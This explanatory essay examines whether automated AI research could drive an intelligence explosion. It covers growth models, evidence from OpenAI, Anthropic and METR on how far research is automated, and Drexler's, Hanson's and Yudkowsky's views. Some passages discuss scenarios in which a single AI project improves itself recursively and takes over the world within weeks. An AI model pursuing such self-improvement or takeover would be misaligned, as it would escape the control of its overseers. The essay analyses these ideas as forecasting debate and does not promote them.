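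If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total by that date is finite, however fast the gains grow. Reaching infinity by a given date requires generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. Times that halve with each generation shrink fast enough, which is why infinitely many generations of Chalmers's machines fit into four years.

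Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. A better pre-training method takes months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

With this correction, efficiency no longer becomes infinite, but the practical difference may be small. When β is 0.5, as before, the fifth doubling takes three months, about as long as a major training run can take today. It ends after nearly 34 months, with software 32 times as efficient as at the start. Suppose that every generation after that takes exactly three months, and that research during each one proceeds at the speed set by the software available when it began. At 41 months, when efficiency in the continuous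 version becomes infinite, it is 124 times its starting level. It passes 1,000 times its starting level after about 46 months, compared with 40 in the continuous version.

Ord expects an explosion to go through three phases. Progress would accelerate while automation shortened the generation time, settle into steady but very fast exponential growth once it could fall no further, and level off as the software approached some ceiling. He warns that this could still be dangerous, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

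### An explosion of labour

Ord makes another correction that matters more for narrow AI. A in the equation stands for efficiency, so as it grows, the chips run more automated researchers, but each stays as capable as the first ones. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and says a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. He suggests treating the equation as a lower bound, because the automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

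This makes it easier for narrow AI to start the process. The equation has no term for breadth of ability. Eth and Davidson call the workers in their toy model "AGIs" (artificial general intelligences), but all the workers do is write papers about AI. The doublings would come just as fast even if the workers were very bad at everything else.

It also makes the result less dramatic for everyone outside AI research, since a thousandfold gain in efficiency only gives a company a thousand times as many automated researchers. Ord points out that a measure of ability in one field can rise to infinity while a broader measure stays finite. For example, an infinite average time between mistakes only means that the system gets every task of that kind right. Even with unlimited computing power, current methods might not succeed in fields where a program cannot score the answers.

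A labour explosion could spread to other abilities in at least two ways. One is for AI companies to use better training methods to build more capable systems, which they usually prefer to building cheaper ones. Chan and colleagues model such gains as a proportional increase in the effective number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could well understate the gains, because even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

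The other way is for the automated researchers to discover how to make AI learn any subject quickly. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a scenario in which AI first automates its own research and within months develops a learning method as efficient as a person's. It then learns other fields from mostly artificial data, with a little human data or real-world experience as a check. The explosion there produces general AI rather than requiring it. The scenario depends on a discovery that nobody has yet made, and a thousand times as much research labour might lead to it much sooner or might not be enough.

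Data could also make the spread uneven. An AI system working on AI can change some code, run it and see whether the result is better. Chan and colleagues expect feedback in biology to be slower, noisier or more expensive. METR lists gains specific to research and development as one reason an acceleration might fizzle out. In that case, narrow AI would have started an explosion in its own field, but the thinking of most people outside that field would be worth about as much as before.

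### Is the present loop strong enough?

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much too weak to get that far. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculated that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

In a sequel, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam calls this calibration tentative and argues that extra AI labour produces far less research than it does in the optimistic models. OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the relationship follows a power law, each doubling of tokens yielded roughly 7% more experiments. Naam disputes the assumptions in Eth and Davidson's toy model, where doubling the number of researchers doubles the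 number of papers, and in Chan and colleagues' calculation, where it makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

The 7% and 2.6-times figures measure different things, so the gap between them is less decisive than it looks. Token counts are a poor proxy for the number of researchers, since an AI system can use many more tokens thinking about the same problem. The number of experiments doesn't show whether they became larger or better. OpenAI's human staff were also still directing the work, and full automation would remove any delay they caused. But if a shortage of chips held back the experiments, automation would not fix that.

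Ho and Whitfill's estimates have the opposite weakness. They concern human researchers, so they can't show how much an extra copy of an AI system adds to a team that already has a million. It is quite possible that r is well above 1 for the kind of research labour humans do, and that AI copies supply much less of that labour than you would expect from their number. METR thinks the most uncertain relationship in its model is how better AI affects the pace of algorithmic progress.

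Naam's evidence on large teams of AI agents points towards weak returns. In the clearest experiments he found, each tenfold increase in the number of agents brings the same small gain on hard problems, or a smaller gain each time. Returns like these could not sustain the loop if every doubling of efficiency needed a fixed percentage more research than the last. The most impressive example on the other side is an 88-hour run in which about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Naam answers that the number of agents is only an input. The run proves that a very large team can make a major discovery, but without a comparison nobody knows whether a tenth as many agents would have managed it too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he adds that the research tasks AI handles inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter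 than influential forecasts predicted.

Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level an explosion needs, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Recent figures from Anthropic fit their view without confirming it. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics reply that Anthropic's spending on computing power grew even faster. If they are right, the faster improvement is weak evidence about whether AI could keep accelerating its own research on a fixed supply of chips.

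Better measurements would narrow the disagreement but could not end it. Ord shows that returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we already know the shape of the relationship between ability and progress, because strong early returns can fade and weak ones can improve. Chan and colleagues want governments to require AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running automated researchers. These reports would at least help outsiders separate the effect of AI labour from the effect of buying more chips.

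## Is AI research a narrow task?

Eth and Davidson start with a system that can do the work of any remote researcher or engineer at a leading AI company. Such a system is narrow only if that work is narrow. Everyone who does the work is a specialist, which suggests that it might be narrow, but a specialist's job can also depend on abilities that are useful almost everywhere, such as planning a month's work, noticing that an idea has failed, or telling a solid result from a lucky one.

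### What AI researchers do

Economists usually track automation by splitting jobs into tasks. Their standard American source, O\*NET, describes about 1,000 occupations. Its entry for the one nearest to AI research begins with analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could mean almost anything. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a much finer breakdown, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. Most of the work belongs to one of five broad parts:

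- writing code, for experiments and for the systems that serve a finished model to its users
- running experiments, which includes launching training runs, catching faults while they are under way and keeping large clusters of chips healthy
- choosing questions, such as what to try next and whether a promising training recipe deserves a bigger test
- judging results, which means deciding whether a gain is real and whether it will survive in a larger model
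- managing people and computing power, so that both go to the projects that need them most

Epoch AI rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. It calls the ratings subjective and warns that a list of what people do now may be the wrong list. For example, a human researcher has to write a memo about an experiment for colleagues, but AI systems may share results in other ways. They may also make progress in ways that look nothing like present-day research.

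### One field or a bundle of general skills?

One argument for calling AI research narrow is that so much of it is software work. The main premise of Hyperdimensional's policy essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* is that AI research consists largely of making complex programs more efficient, testing ways to train models and building interfaces, and that much of this is software engineering. Changes to code also get quick feedback, and AI companies know AI research better than any other field, so they are well placed to build training tasks for it and to notice when a system does it badly.

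Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI has already automated a major part of AI research. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) relies partly on METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Epoch AI objects that the benchmarks behind the measure miss much of what makes research difficult. Adjusting a small language model is very different from coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success.

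On the opposing view, AI research is not a narrow task, because these harder parts rely on skills that have little to do with AI. A researcher who commits a thousand chips to an experiment for a month has to guess which result will matter, weigh the experiment against other uses of the chips, persuade colleagues, and stop in time if it goes badly. Someone who can do this and learn a new subject from its literature could probably do well in economics or drug discovery after some study. A machine with the same abilities would already be close to general AI, so nobody could automate all of AI research long before building general AI.

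That argument is weaker than it seems, because the same person might need years to learn to choose good questions in drug discovery. Part of a researcher's judgement is knowledge of a single field, such as which improvements in small models tend to disappear in large ones. A machine might learn this from records of past experiments without getting better at anything else. The disagreement is about how much of research judgement is specific to one field in this way.

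Many AI researchers distinguish having research ideas from carrying them out. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar progression, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently and eventually makes discoveries. One said that a model really good at coding is "almost already very good" at AI research. Fifteen separated ideas from execution and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that machines would produce ideas easily but struggle to discard the bad ones. A doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre, that a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which.

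Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Both groups had reasons to lean the way they did. Company researchers see progress at first hand, but their employers have investors to impress. One academic participant said criticism was part of the culture, and another interviewee said that raising the subject in academic circles could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The sample was also far from random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through recommendations and professional contacts. Optimists and sceptics agreed that ideas would probably be harder to automate than execution, and *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reported the same view among researchers a year earlier. Since these forecasts were made, several groups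 have given agents real research to do.

### Tests with a score and without one

Agents do very well when they can measure their success with a score. The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* describes a study by Chen Yueh-Han, a research fellow at Anthropic, who built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8. Each had to correct one kind of unwanted behaviour in another model. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip and kept whatever raised the score. The agents improved the target model on all ten benchmarks without making it worse overall. Within six hours on average, the best automated method beat those that experienced human researchers had proposed. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. This approach works only to the extent that the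 benchmarks capture what the developers want, and people still have to build and maintain the benchmarks.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model two problems without a score. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was about the structure of the personas that language models can adopt, and how to control them. The second was how to detect when the data in a table have drifted from what a model expects. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for experiments, and full use of a computer and the web. People who had worked for months on the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

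The engineering went better than most people close to the project had expected. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical fault they couldn't get past was a bug in the software that ran them. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors.

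The agents had trouble choosing research directions and judging their own work. Both came up with hypotheses much like the original authors', but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, although they could see the balance and had instructions to use it. In about fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to the papers and left the research design largely unchanged. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

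Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written what they were reading, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, nearly all the same failures recurred, so the set-up probably didn't cause them. They had not yet tried Opus 5 or Fable 5, and stronger models may do better.

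Even so, the failures give some support to the view that the hard parts of AI research are general, because hardly any of them are specific to AI research. An agent that settles on a plan too early, ignores its budget and responds to criticism by adding caveats would also do poor work in management consulting or history. Fixing those faults would probably improve AI at long projects of every kind.

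However, nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of their progress depends on open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't either. If better models come mostly from thousands of small improvements on well-defined measures, agents like Chen's could do much of the work without producing good research ideas.

Accounts from OpenAI's staff suggest that ideas do matter and that people still supply most of them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), the researchers responsible for the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited all its central ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but worked well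 only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These recollections cover only two models, and it is hard to say afterwards who thought of what, but the change within two months is notable. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

Developers might also be able to train AI agents to have better judgement. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment raised many of the same objections as the human experts, though they mixed fatal objections with trivial ones. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers can use their verdicts as a training score, which would make choosing and judging research much more like the tasks agents already do well. But both papers in the experiment were bad, so we can't tell from it whether the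 reviewers would have recognised a good one.

### What the companies' figures leave out

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, measures how often agents finish real research tasks by themselves. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied greatly by type of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

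The researchers in the interviews expected a different order. Some of the coding is harder for agents than some of the analysis. The labels may explain part of the difference, since "communication" at OpenAI may mostly mean short updates, while the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had to write a whole paper and wrote it badly. In any case, AI can do some of the coding and some of the research, but not all of either.

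OpenAI's figures cover only the tasks that people chose to delegate, and the company warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks they chose. They also provide little evidence about agents' ability to decide what the tasks should be, since a task has to exist before anyone can delegate it. In an earlier analysis, summarised in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research and found that high-level planning was still rare.

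Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development, where "leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Mint reports that more than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic based its estimates on Slack messages and other internal records, which could easily miss work that leaves little written trace, such as a conversation in which somebody talks a colleague out of a bad project. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. The percentage also doesn't measure how much the work mattered, so the 26% that Claude leads might contribute half of the progress or hardly any.

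METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR had data covering about 11 weeks of investigation and held about 15 interviews with key staff. The blogger Zvi quotes the main results at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). Since October 2025, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure for the overall speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

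METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. This weakens the sceptics' reply about Anthropic's spending on chips but does not refute it, because a company also uses chips to run experiments and agents. METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

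The estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", the kind that benchmarks can measure and that agents are best at improving. If AI speeds up progress only on tasks with a score, METR's method would detect that speedup but miss the lack of one elsewhere. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted people and seldom contributed on its own. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish took METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

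### The arithmetic of the work that remains

Thorstad's point that one slow component can limit a whole process applies directly to a partly automated laboratory. Suppose a project takes 100 days and people must still do five days of the work. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would take five days, so it could never go more than 20 times as fast. If people must do only one day of the work, the limit is 100 times. In general, if people do a fraction *f* of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, then:

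speed-up = 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*)

| Share people must still do | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

When AI is very fast, automating the last few per cent of the work adds far more speed than automating the first few. Cutting the human share from 50% to 45% raises the limit on the speedup from 2 times to 2.2, while cutting it from 6% to 1% raises the limit from about 17 times to 100. A company could therefore automate steadily for years with modest results and then speed up abruptly near the end. But a laboratory that still needs people for a fifth of the work might already go nearly five times as fast. In its review of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February, METR (2026) objected, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked the chance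 of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

The share in this formula is a share of the time the work used to take, not of the tasks. If AI took over 57 of 60 tasks but the other three used to take half of the researchers' time, the limit would be 2. For the same reason, nobody can put Anthropic's 26% into the formula. Claude may need an hour of supervision on a task it leads, and people may spend only minutes on a task that counts as collaboration.

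Measures of output have a similar problem. In an analysis that some of his colleagues disagree with, Thomas Kwa of METR asked what an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output implies about the speed of its research. If programming used to take half of researchers' time and every project needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant programming would only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. If the company produces eight times as much code, either the other work took less than an eighth of the time or people are now writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

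The second explanation probably accounts for much of it. In an earlier staff survey by Anthropic, 27% of the work done with Claude's help was on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, such as optional tools and exploratory projects. In a survey report, METR (2026) warns that people's estimates of how much faster they work will tend to exceed the increase in the value of their work, partly for this reason. This may help explain a gap in the Anthropic assessment. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, yet progress had only doubled. Exaggeration and time spent waiting for experiments may also account for some of this sixfold difference.

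### Does the human share shrink or stay?

As AI speeds up its part of the work, the human part takes up a growing share of the remaining time. In the example with five days of human work, people's tasks grow from 5% of the project to all of it. OpenAI has warned that tasks that are hard to automate could slow progress as they become a larger part of its researchers' workloads.

AI can also create work for people. TechRadar reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. If a person needs an hour to check one day's worth of AI output, checking 95 days' worth takes almost 12 eight-hour days. People would then spend about 17 days on the project instead of five, and the limit on the speedup would fall from 20 times to about 6. Better agents would need less checking, but a company that gives them more important work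 may want to check it more carefully.

People may also choose to spend longer on their part. Replying to a reader in his newsletter, Import AI, Clark wrote that he expects people to raise the quality of whatever AI can't yet fully do. A researcher who no longer has to write code might spend the whole week choosing the next experiment. That would keep the human share high while making it more valuable, so the formula would understate the benefit, because it assumes that the work itself stays the same.

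There are equally good reasons to expect the share to shrink. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months. Some human tasks will disappear when there are fewer humans to coordinate. Companies also have a strong motive to remove people from the process once they are slowing it down, and one professor told Field and colleagues that companies would try to do this "by all means".

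A company can sometimes replace human judgement with more computing power. Suppose a good researcher picks a successful experiment one time in five and an agent does so one time in fifty. The agent can match the researcher's successes by running ten times as many experiments. This is practical if each experiment takes a few minutes on one chip and a program can tell which ones worked, but not if each takes a month on ten thousand chips. Human judgement is therefore likely to remain necessary longest where experiments are biggest and their results are hardest to interpret. How much of AI research is like this depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models.

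### From coding to research to everything else

In the best-known forecast of this process, *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues put superhuman general ability last. The scenario begins with a superhuman coder, which does the programming involved in AI research as well as the best engineers, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Next comes a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all the mental work of the field, including choosing experiments. It is followed by a system far better at AI research than any person, and then by one that surpasses people at every kind of mental work. Each system speeds up the development of the next, so the acceleration is well under way before AI is superhuman at everything.

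Kirgis and colleagues' results fit the first step of this sequence, since their agents could do the engineering but not the research. OpenAI's figures fit it less well, because its agents still failed at three-quarters of one kind of coding task while some researchers were already crediting Codex with insights. The stages seem to overlap, so a company may never reach a moment when coding is finished and research begins.

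Progress might also stall after AI has mastered coding but before it can do research. Clark sees little evidence that AI can produce the rare insights that change a field, but thinks that better engineering alone would still make some companies faster and let them do more with fewer people. People would then supply the ideas while AI did most of the other work, and the time people took to come up with ideas would limit the speed-up.

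The two views of AI research differ on how soon a system that automates it could do other work. If research judgement is mostly knowledge of one field, a superhuman AI researcher could exist for some time without being much use to a hospital or a court, as the order of events in *AI 2027* allows. If it is mostly general, that stage will be short or absent, because a system that can do all of AI research will also be able to do most other mental work. Kirgis and colleagues' method could help to settle this, and another group has already tried something similar in the natural sciences. If a future model writes AI papers that experts accept, researchers could test whether it does as well on unpublished questions in chemistry or economics.

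## Could many specialised systems replace one general system?

Even if AI research takes hundreds of different skills, no single system has to have them all. In a laboratory, the engineer who keeps the chips running may not know how to design a benchmark, so a colleague does it. AI systems could divide research in the same way. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that many task-focused systems could together bring about an intelligence explosion and supply every ability people expect from general AI.

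### Drexler's AI services

In Drexler's model, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. His argument about research has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up every human task, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore let people automate and speed up all of AI research.

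The argument's first step assumes that AI can do everything people do, and anyone who doubts this will reject the argument. The argument also leaves the timing open. But it doesn't require any one machine to do the whole job. Inventing a training algorithm, building a benchmark, searching for better network designs and laying out a chip are only loosely connected tasks, and none of them requires a system that can do everything.

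Specialised systems can still improve recursively as a group, even if none of them modifies itself. If one finds a better training algorithm, developers can use it to build new versions of all the others, including the one that looks for training algorithms. Drexler pointed out that AI research already works this way, with many separate groups improving one another's tools. He expected people to keep supplying the fundamental innovations for some time, but thought automating even narrow searches could greatly speed up the testing of their ideas.

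Drexler defined general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. By that definition, the same set of services has general intelligence if one of them builds new services. Like a large hospital, the set has a broad range of abilities and can learn, but it is not unified. Drexler's argument therefore still includes general ability, but not a single general machine.

The definition depends on separating learning from competence. If a drug stopped an expert from forming new memories, we would still consider the expert intelligent. Developers routinely separate the two by training a system, freezing it and releasing a version that never learns again. The systems people use therefore don't need to be able to build anything.

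### How a request would pass through the services

Suppose a hospital wants a tool that translates its discharge instructions into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. In Drexler's scheme, the request might go through these stages:

1. A conversational system asks who will read the instructions, how quickly the hospital needs them and which mistakes would be dangerous.
2. A second system turns the answers into a specification. Every dose must match the original, for example, and a reader without medical training must be able to follow the text.
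3. A third looks for existing services that are close to what the hospital needs. It finds a general Tigrinya translator and a medical translator for Arabic, but nothing that does both.
4. A development system combines and retrains these, produces several candidates, tests them against the specification and throws out any that get a dose wrong.
5. Separate systems look for faults in the best candidate, and the hospital's staff decide whether to accept it.
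6. The hospital uses a fixed version. Nurses' corrections go back to the development system, which uses them to build the next one.

The finished design also goes into a shared library, so a request for a Somali version would start much further along.

Drexler pictured the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. The Tigrinya request falls into a gap between two tiles, and the development system fills the gap. If it can't, perhaps because there is too little Tigrinya medical text to train on, the request goes to a broader, slower AI research service, which looks for a way to learn from less text. A method that works would help with many other requests too, so an ordinary customer order could contribute to an intelligence explosion.

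In Drexler's model, "specialised" describes a system's task, and a system with one narrow task may still need very broad knowledge. His example was a translator that only turned one text into another but could benefit from knowing psychology, history, chemistry and engineering.

Drexler's scheme is least convincing at the first stage. A system that can discuss any request, notice what the client forgot to mention and pass the work to the right services would itself be close to general AI. Drexler treated coordination as one more service and argued that a single agent would have to do all the same work internally, where nobody could inspect it. That is a good reply to the claim that a single agent would be simpler, but it doesn't show that all the parts can be narrow. His model may well need a few very general components, even if it can do without a single agent with lasting goals of its own.

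### Hanson's modules

The economist Robin Hanson also divides ability into many parts, and he used this idea to argue against the kind of explosion that Bostrom described. For Hanson, intelligence is just the average ability to do many mental tasks. Brains do these tasks by combining modules refined by evolution, and computers do so with software modules. A system that innovates well across many fields probably needs thousands of good modules. To be far better than everyone else, it would need far better versions of nearly all of them, and no single change would improve them all.

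Suppose a project involves 100 kinds of work, each done by its own module in one day. Making one module ten times faster cuts the project from 100 days to 99.1. If all 100 kinds of work instead relied on a single shared ability, doubling its speed would cut the project to 50 days. Hanson and his opponents disagree largely about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

Hanson thought that no single project could invent superintelligence, and compared it to industry. Someone in the year 1000 who heard that a powerful thing called "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might picture a blacksmith forging one and waving it about in the town square while everybody bows. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions and sits in thousands of places, and Hanson expected superintelligence to be similar.

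When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Hanson objected to the premise that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could build a machine that at first usually loses to a single person with ordinary tools, but could take over the world within weeks. He did not dispute that machines would eventually be better than people at nearly every mental task, or that they could greatly speed up economic growth. Yudkowsky reports that in the 1990s Hanson predicted machine intelligence could make the world economy double in between a month and a year, compared with about 15 years now. Such rapid growth would almost certainly involve a sharp acceleration of AI progress, so Hanson's objection does not rule out an intelligence explosion that happens all over the world.

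Hanson mainly asked why one project would improve so much faster than everybody else. The rest of the world is also trying to write better software, and better software helps everybody write more. A project could keep its discoveries secret so that rivals couldn't build on them, but then it couldn't sell them to pay for further work. He did see copying human brains into computers as one plausible way to get a sudden jump. That would move a great deal of existing intelligence at once, so nobody would have to invent it module by module.

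### The 2008 debate

Hanson had already argued about this at length with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in blog posts in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts. "Foom" is their word for a very sudden takeoff.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that had found a set of tools useful for improving one another, and planned to keep improving them in secret until it could enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had any chance. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools hadn't made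 the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights that come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count as a precedent. The mouse made some work easier, but the people using it had the same brains as before. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he argues that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, while an AI system could use its gains to improve itself.

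Yudkowsky's case for a compact general ability starts from the difference between animals and people. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient problem-solving across fields, and argued that it took relatively little evolutionary change to produce. Humans and chimpanzees share the vast majority of their neural architecture, and evolution took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to get from there to us. If a fairly small change to a shared design led to farming, physics and space travel, improving the equivalent part of an AI system might make it better at nearly everything.

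Hanson agreed that human modules are not very different from those of other primates, but thought the important difference was our ability to pass on innovations. This ability let people build up culture over many generations and outcompete other primates. A person raised alone in a forest, without that culture, would not invent physics. On this account, the chimpanzee comparison shows that a small change can matter a lot, but not that one brain could far surpass others.

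Yudkowsky's explanation of why humans pulled ahead also relies on what others could copy. Chimpanzees fell further behind because human genes did not spread to them. Countries that can import knowledge tend to catch up instead, which is how he explains why China's economy was growing at about 8% a year when Australia's was growing at 3%. He set out the conditions that would make an explosion local, meaning that it happens inside one project, or global:

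| | Local explosion | Global explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of leading projects | Few | Very many |
| Exchange of improvements | Designs differ too much for one project to use another's gains | Systems are similar enough to trade code and skills |
| Secrecy | Projects publish little of their research | Selling an improvement pays better than hiding it |
| Source of each system's gains | Mostly its own work | Mostly research and trade across the whole economy |
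| Projects that fall behind | The leader's advantage grows | They catch up by importing what others know |

Hanson had listed similar factors in 2008, such as leaks, shared standards and the number of competitors, and Yudkowsky had agreed with all of them. But they disagreed about how strong the feedback would be, and Yudkowsky expected it to be strong enough to override the other factors. In his most extreme example, a simple trick produces superintelligence five seconds after somebody finds it, and no rival is likely to find it in that time. He called this example implausible, but the same reasoning works with less extreme numbers. He also conceded to Hanson that a global explosion was not completely unthinkable, partly because open-source chess programs had improved faster when their developers shared ideas.

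Although Yudkowsky emphasised general ability, he did not think an explosion had to begin with general AI. He called Good's all-round requirement far more than necessary, since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or the ability to write a computer science paper. His best guess for the starting point was a system far more capable than a program that automatically speeds up other programs, but far less capable than many fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. Such a system might still have poor social skills, like Bostrom's stereotypical programmer.

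### General first, specialised afterwards

Large language models were general first and specialised later, which neither Drexler nor Hanson had expected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train one model on an enormous variety of data, after which it can summarise text, write computer code and do many other tasks. *DBES* (2026), which presents a benchmark for specialisation inside large models, calls this order "general-then-specialized" and explains that professional uses such as medicine and law still need the specialisation step to reduce factual errors. According to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), companies can adapt a general model to one field fairly easily, but broadening a specialised model usually means rebuilding it from a more general design.

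In a 2019 report, Drexler wrote that generality is "a challenge, not a default", and expected diminishing returns from extending one system across the whole range of human knowledge. When he revisited the report in 2023, he acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this weakened his argument that general agents would be too complicated to build, but he didn't think it settled the matter. He also thought that general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them.

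But he kept the main parts of his model. Developers were still adapting general models to particular jobs, which he took as evidence that generality makes specialisation easier. He expected the best systems to keep combining several models, and he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would be more useful or safer than an equally capable set of task-focused ones. Current practice fits his account of how work is divided better than his original account of the systems that do it. AI companies run large teams of agents that split up a job, but the agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions.

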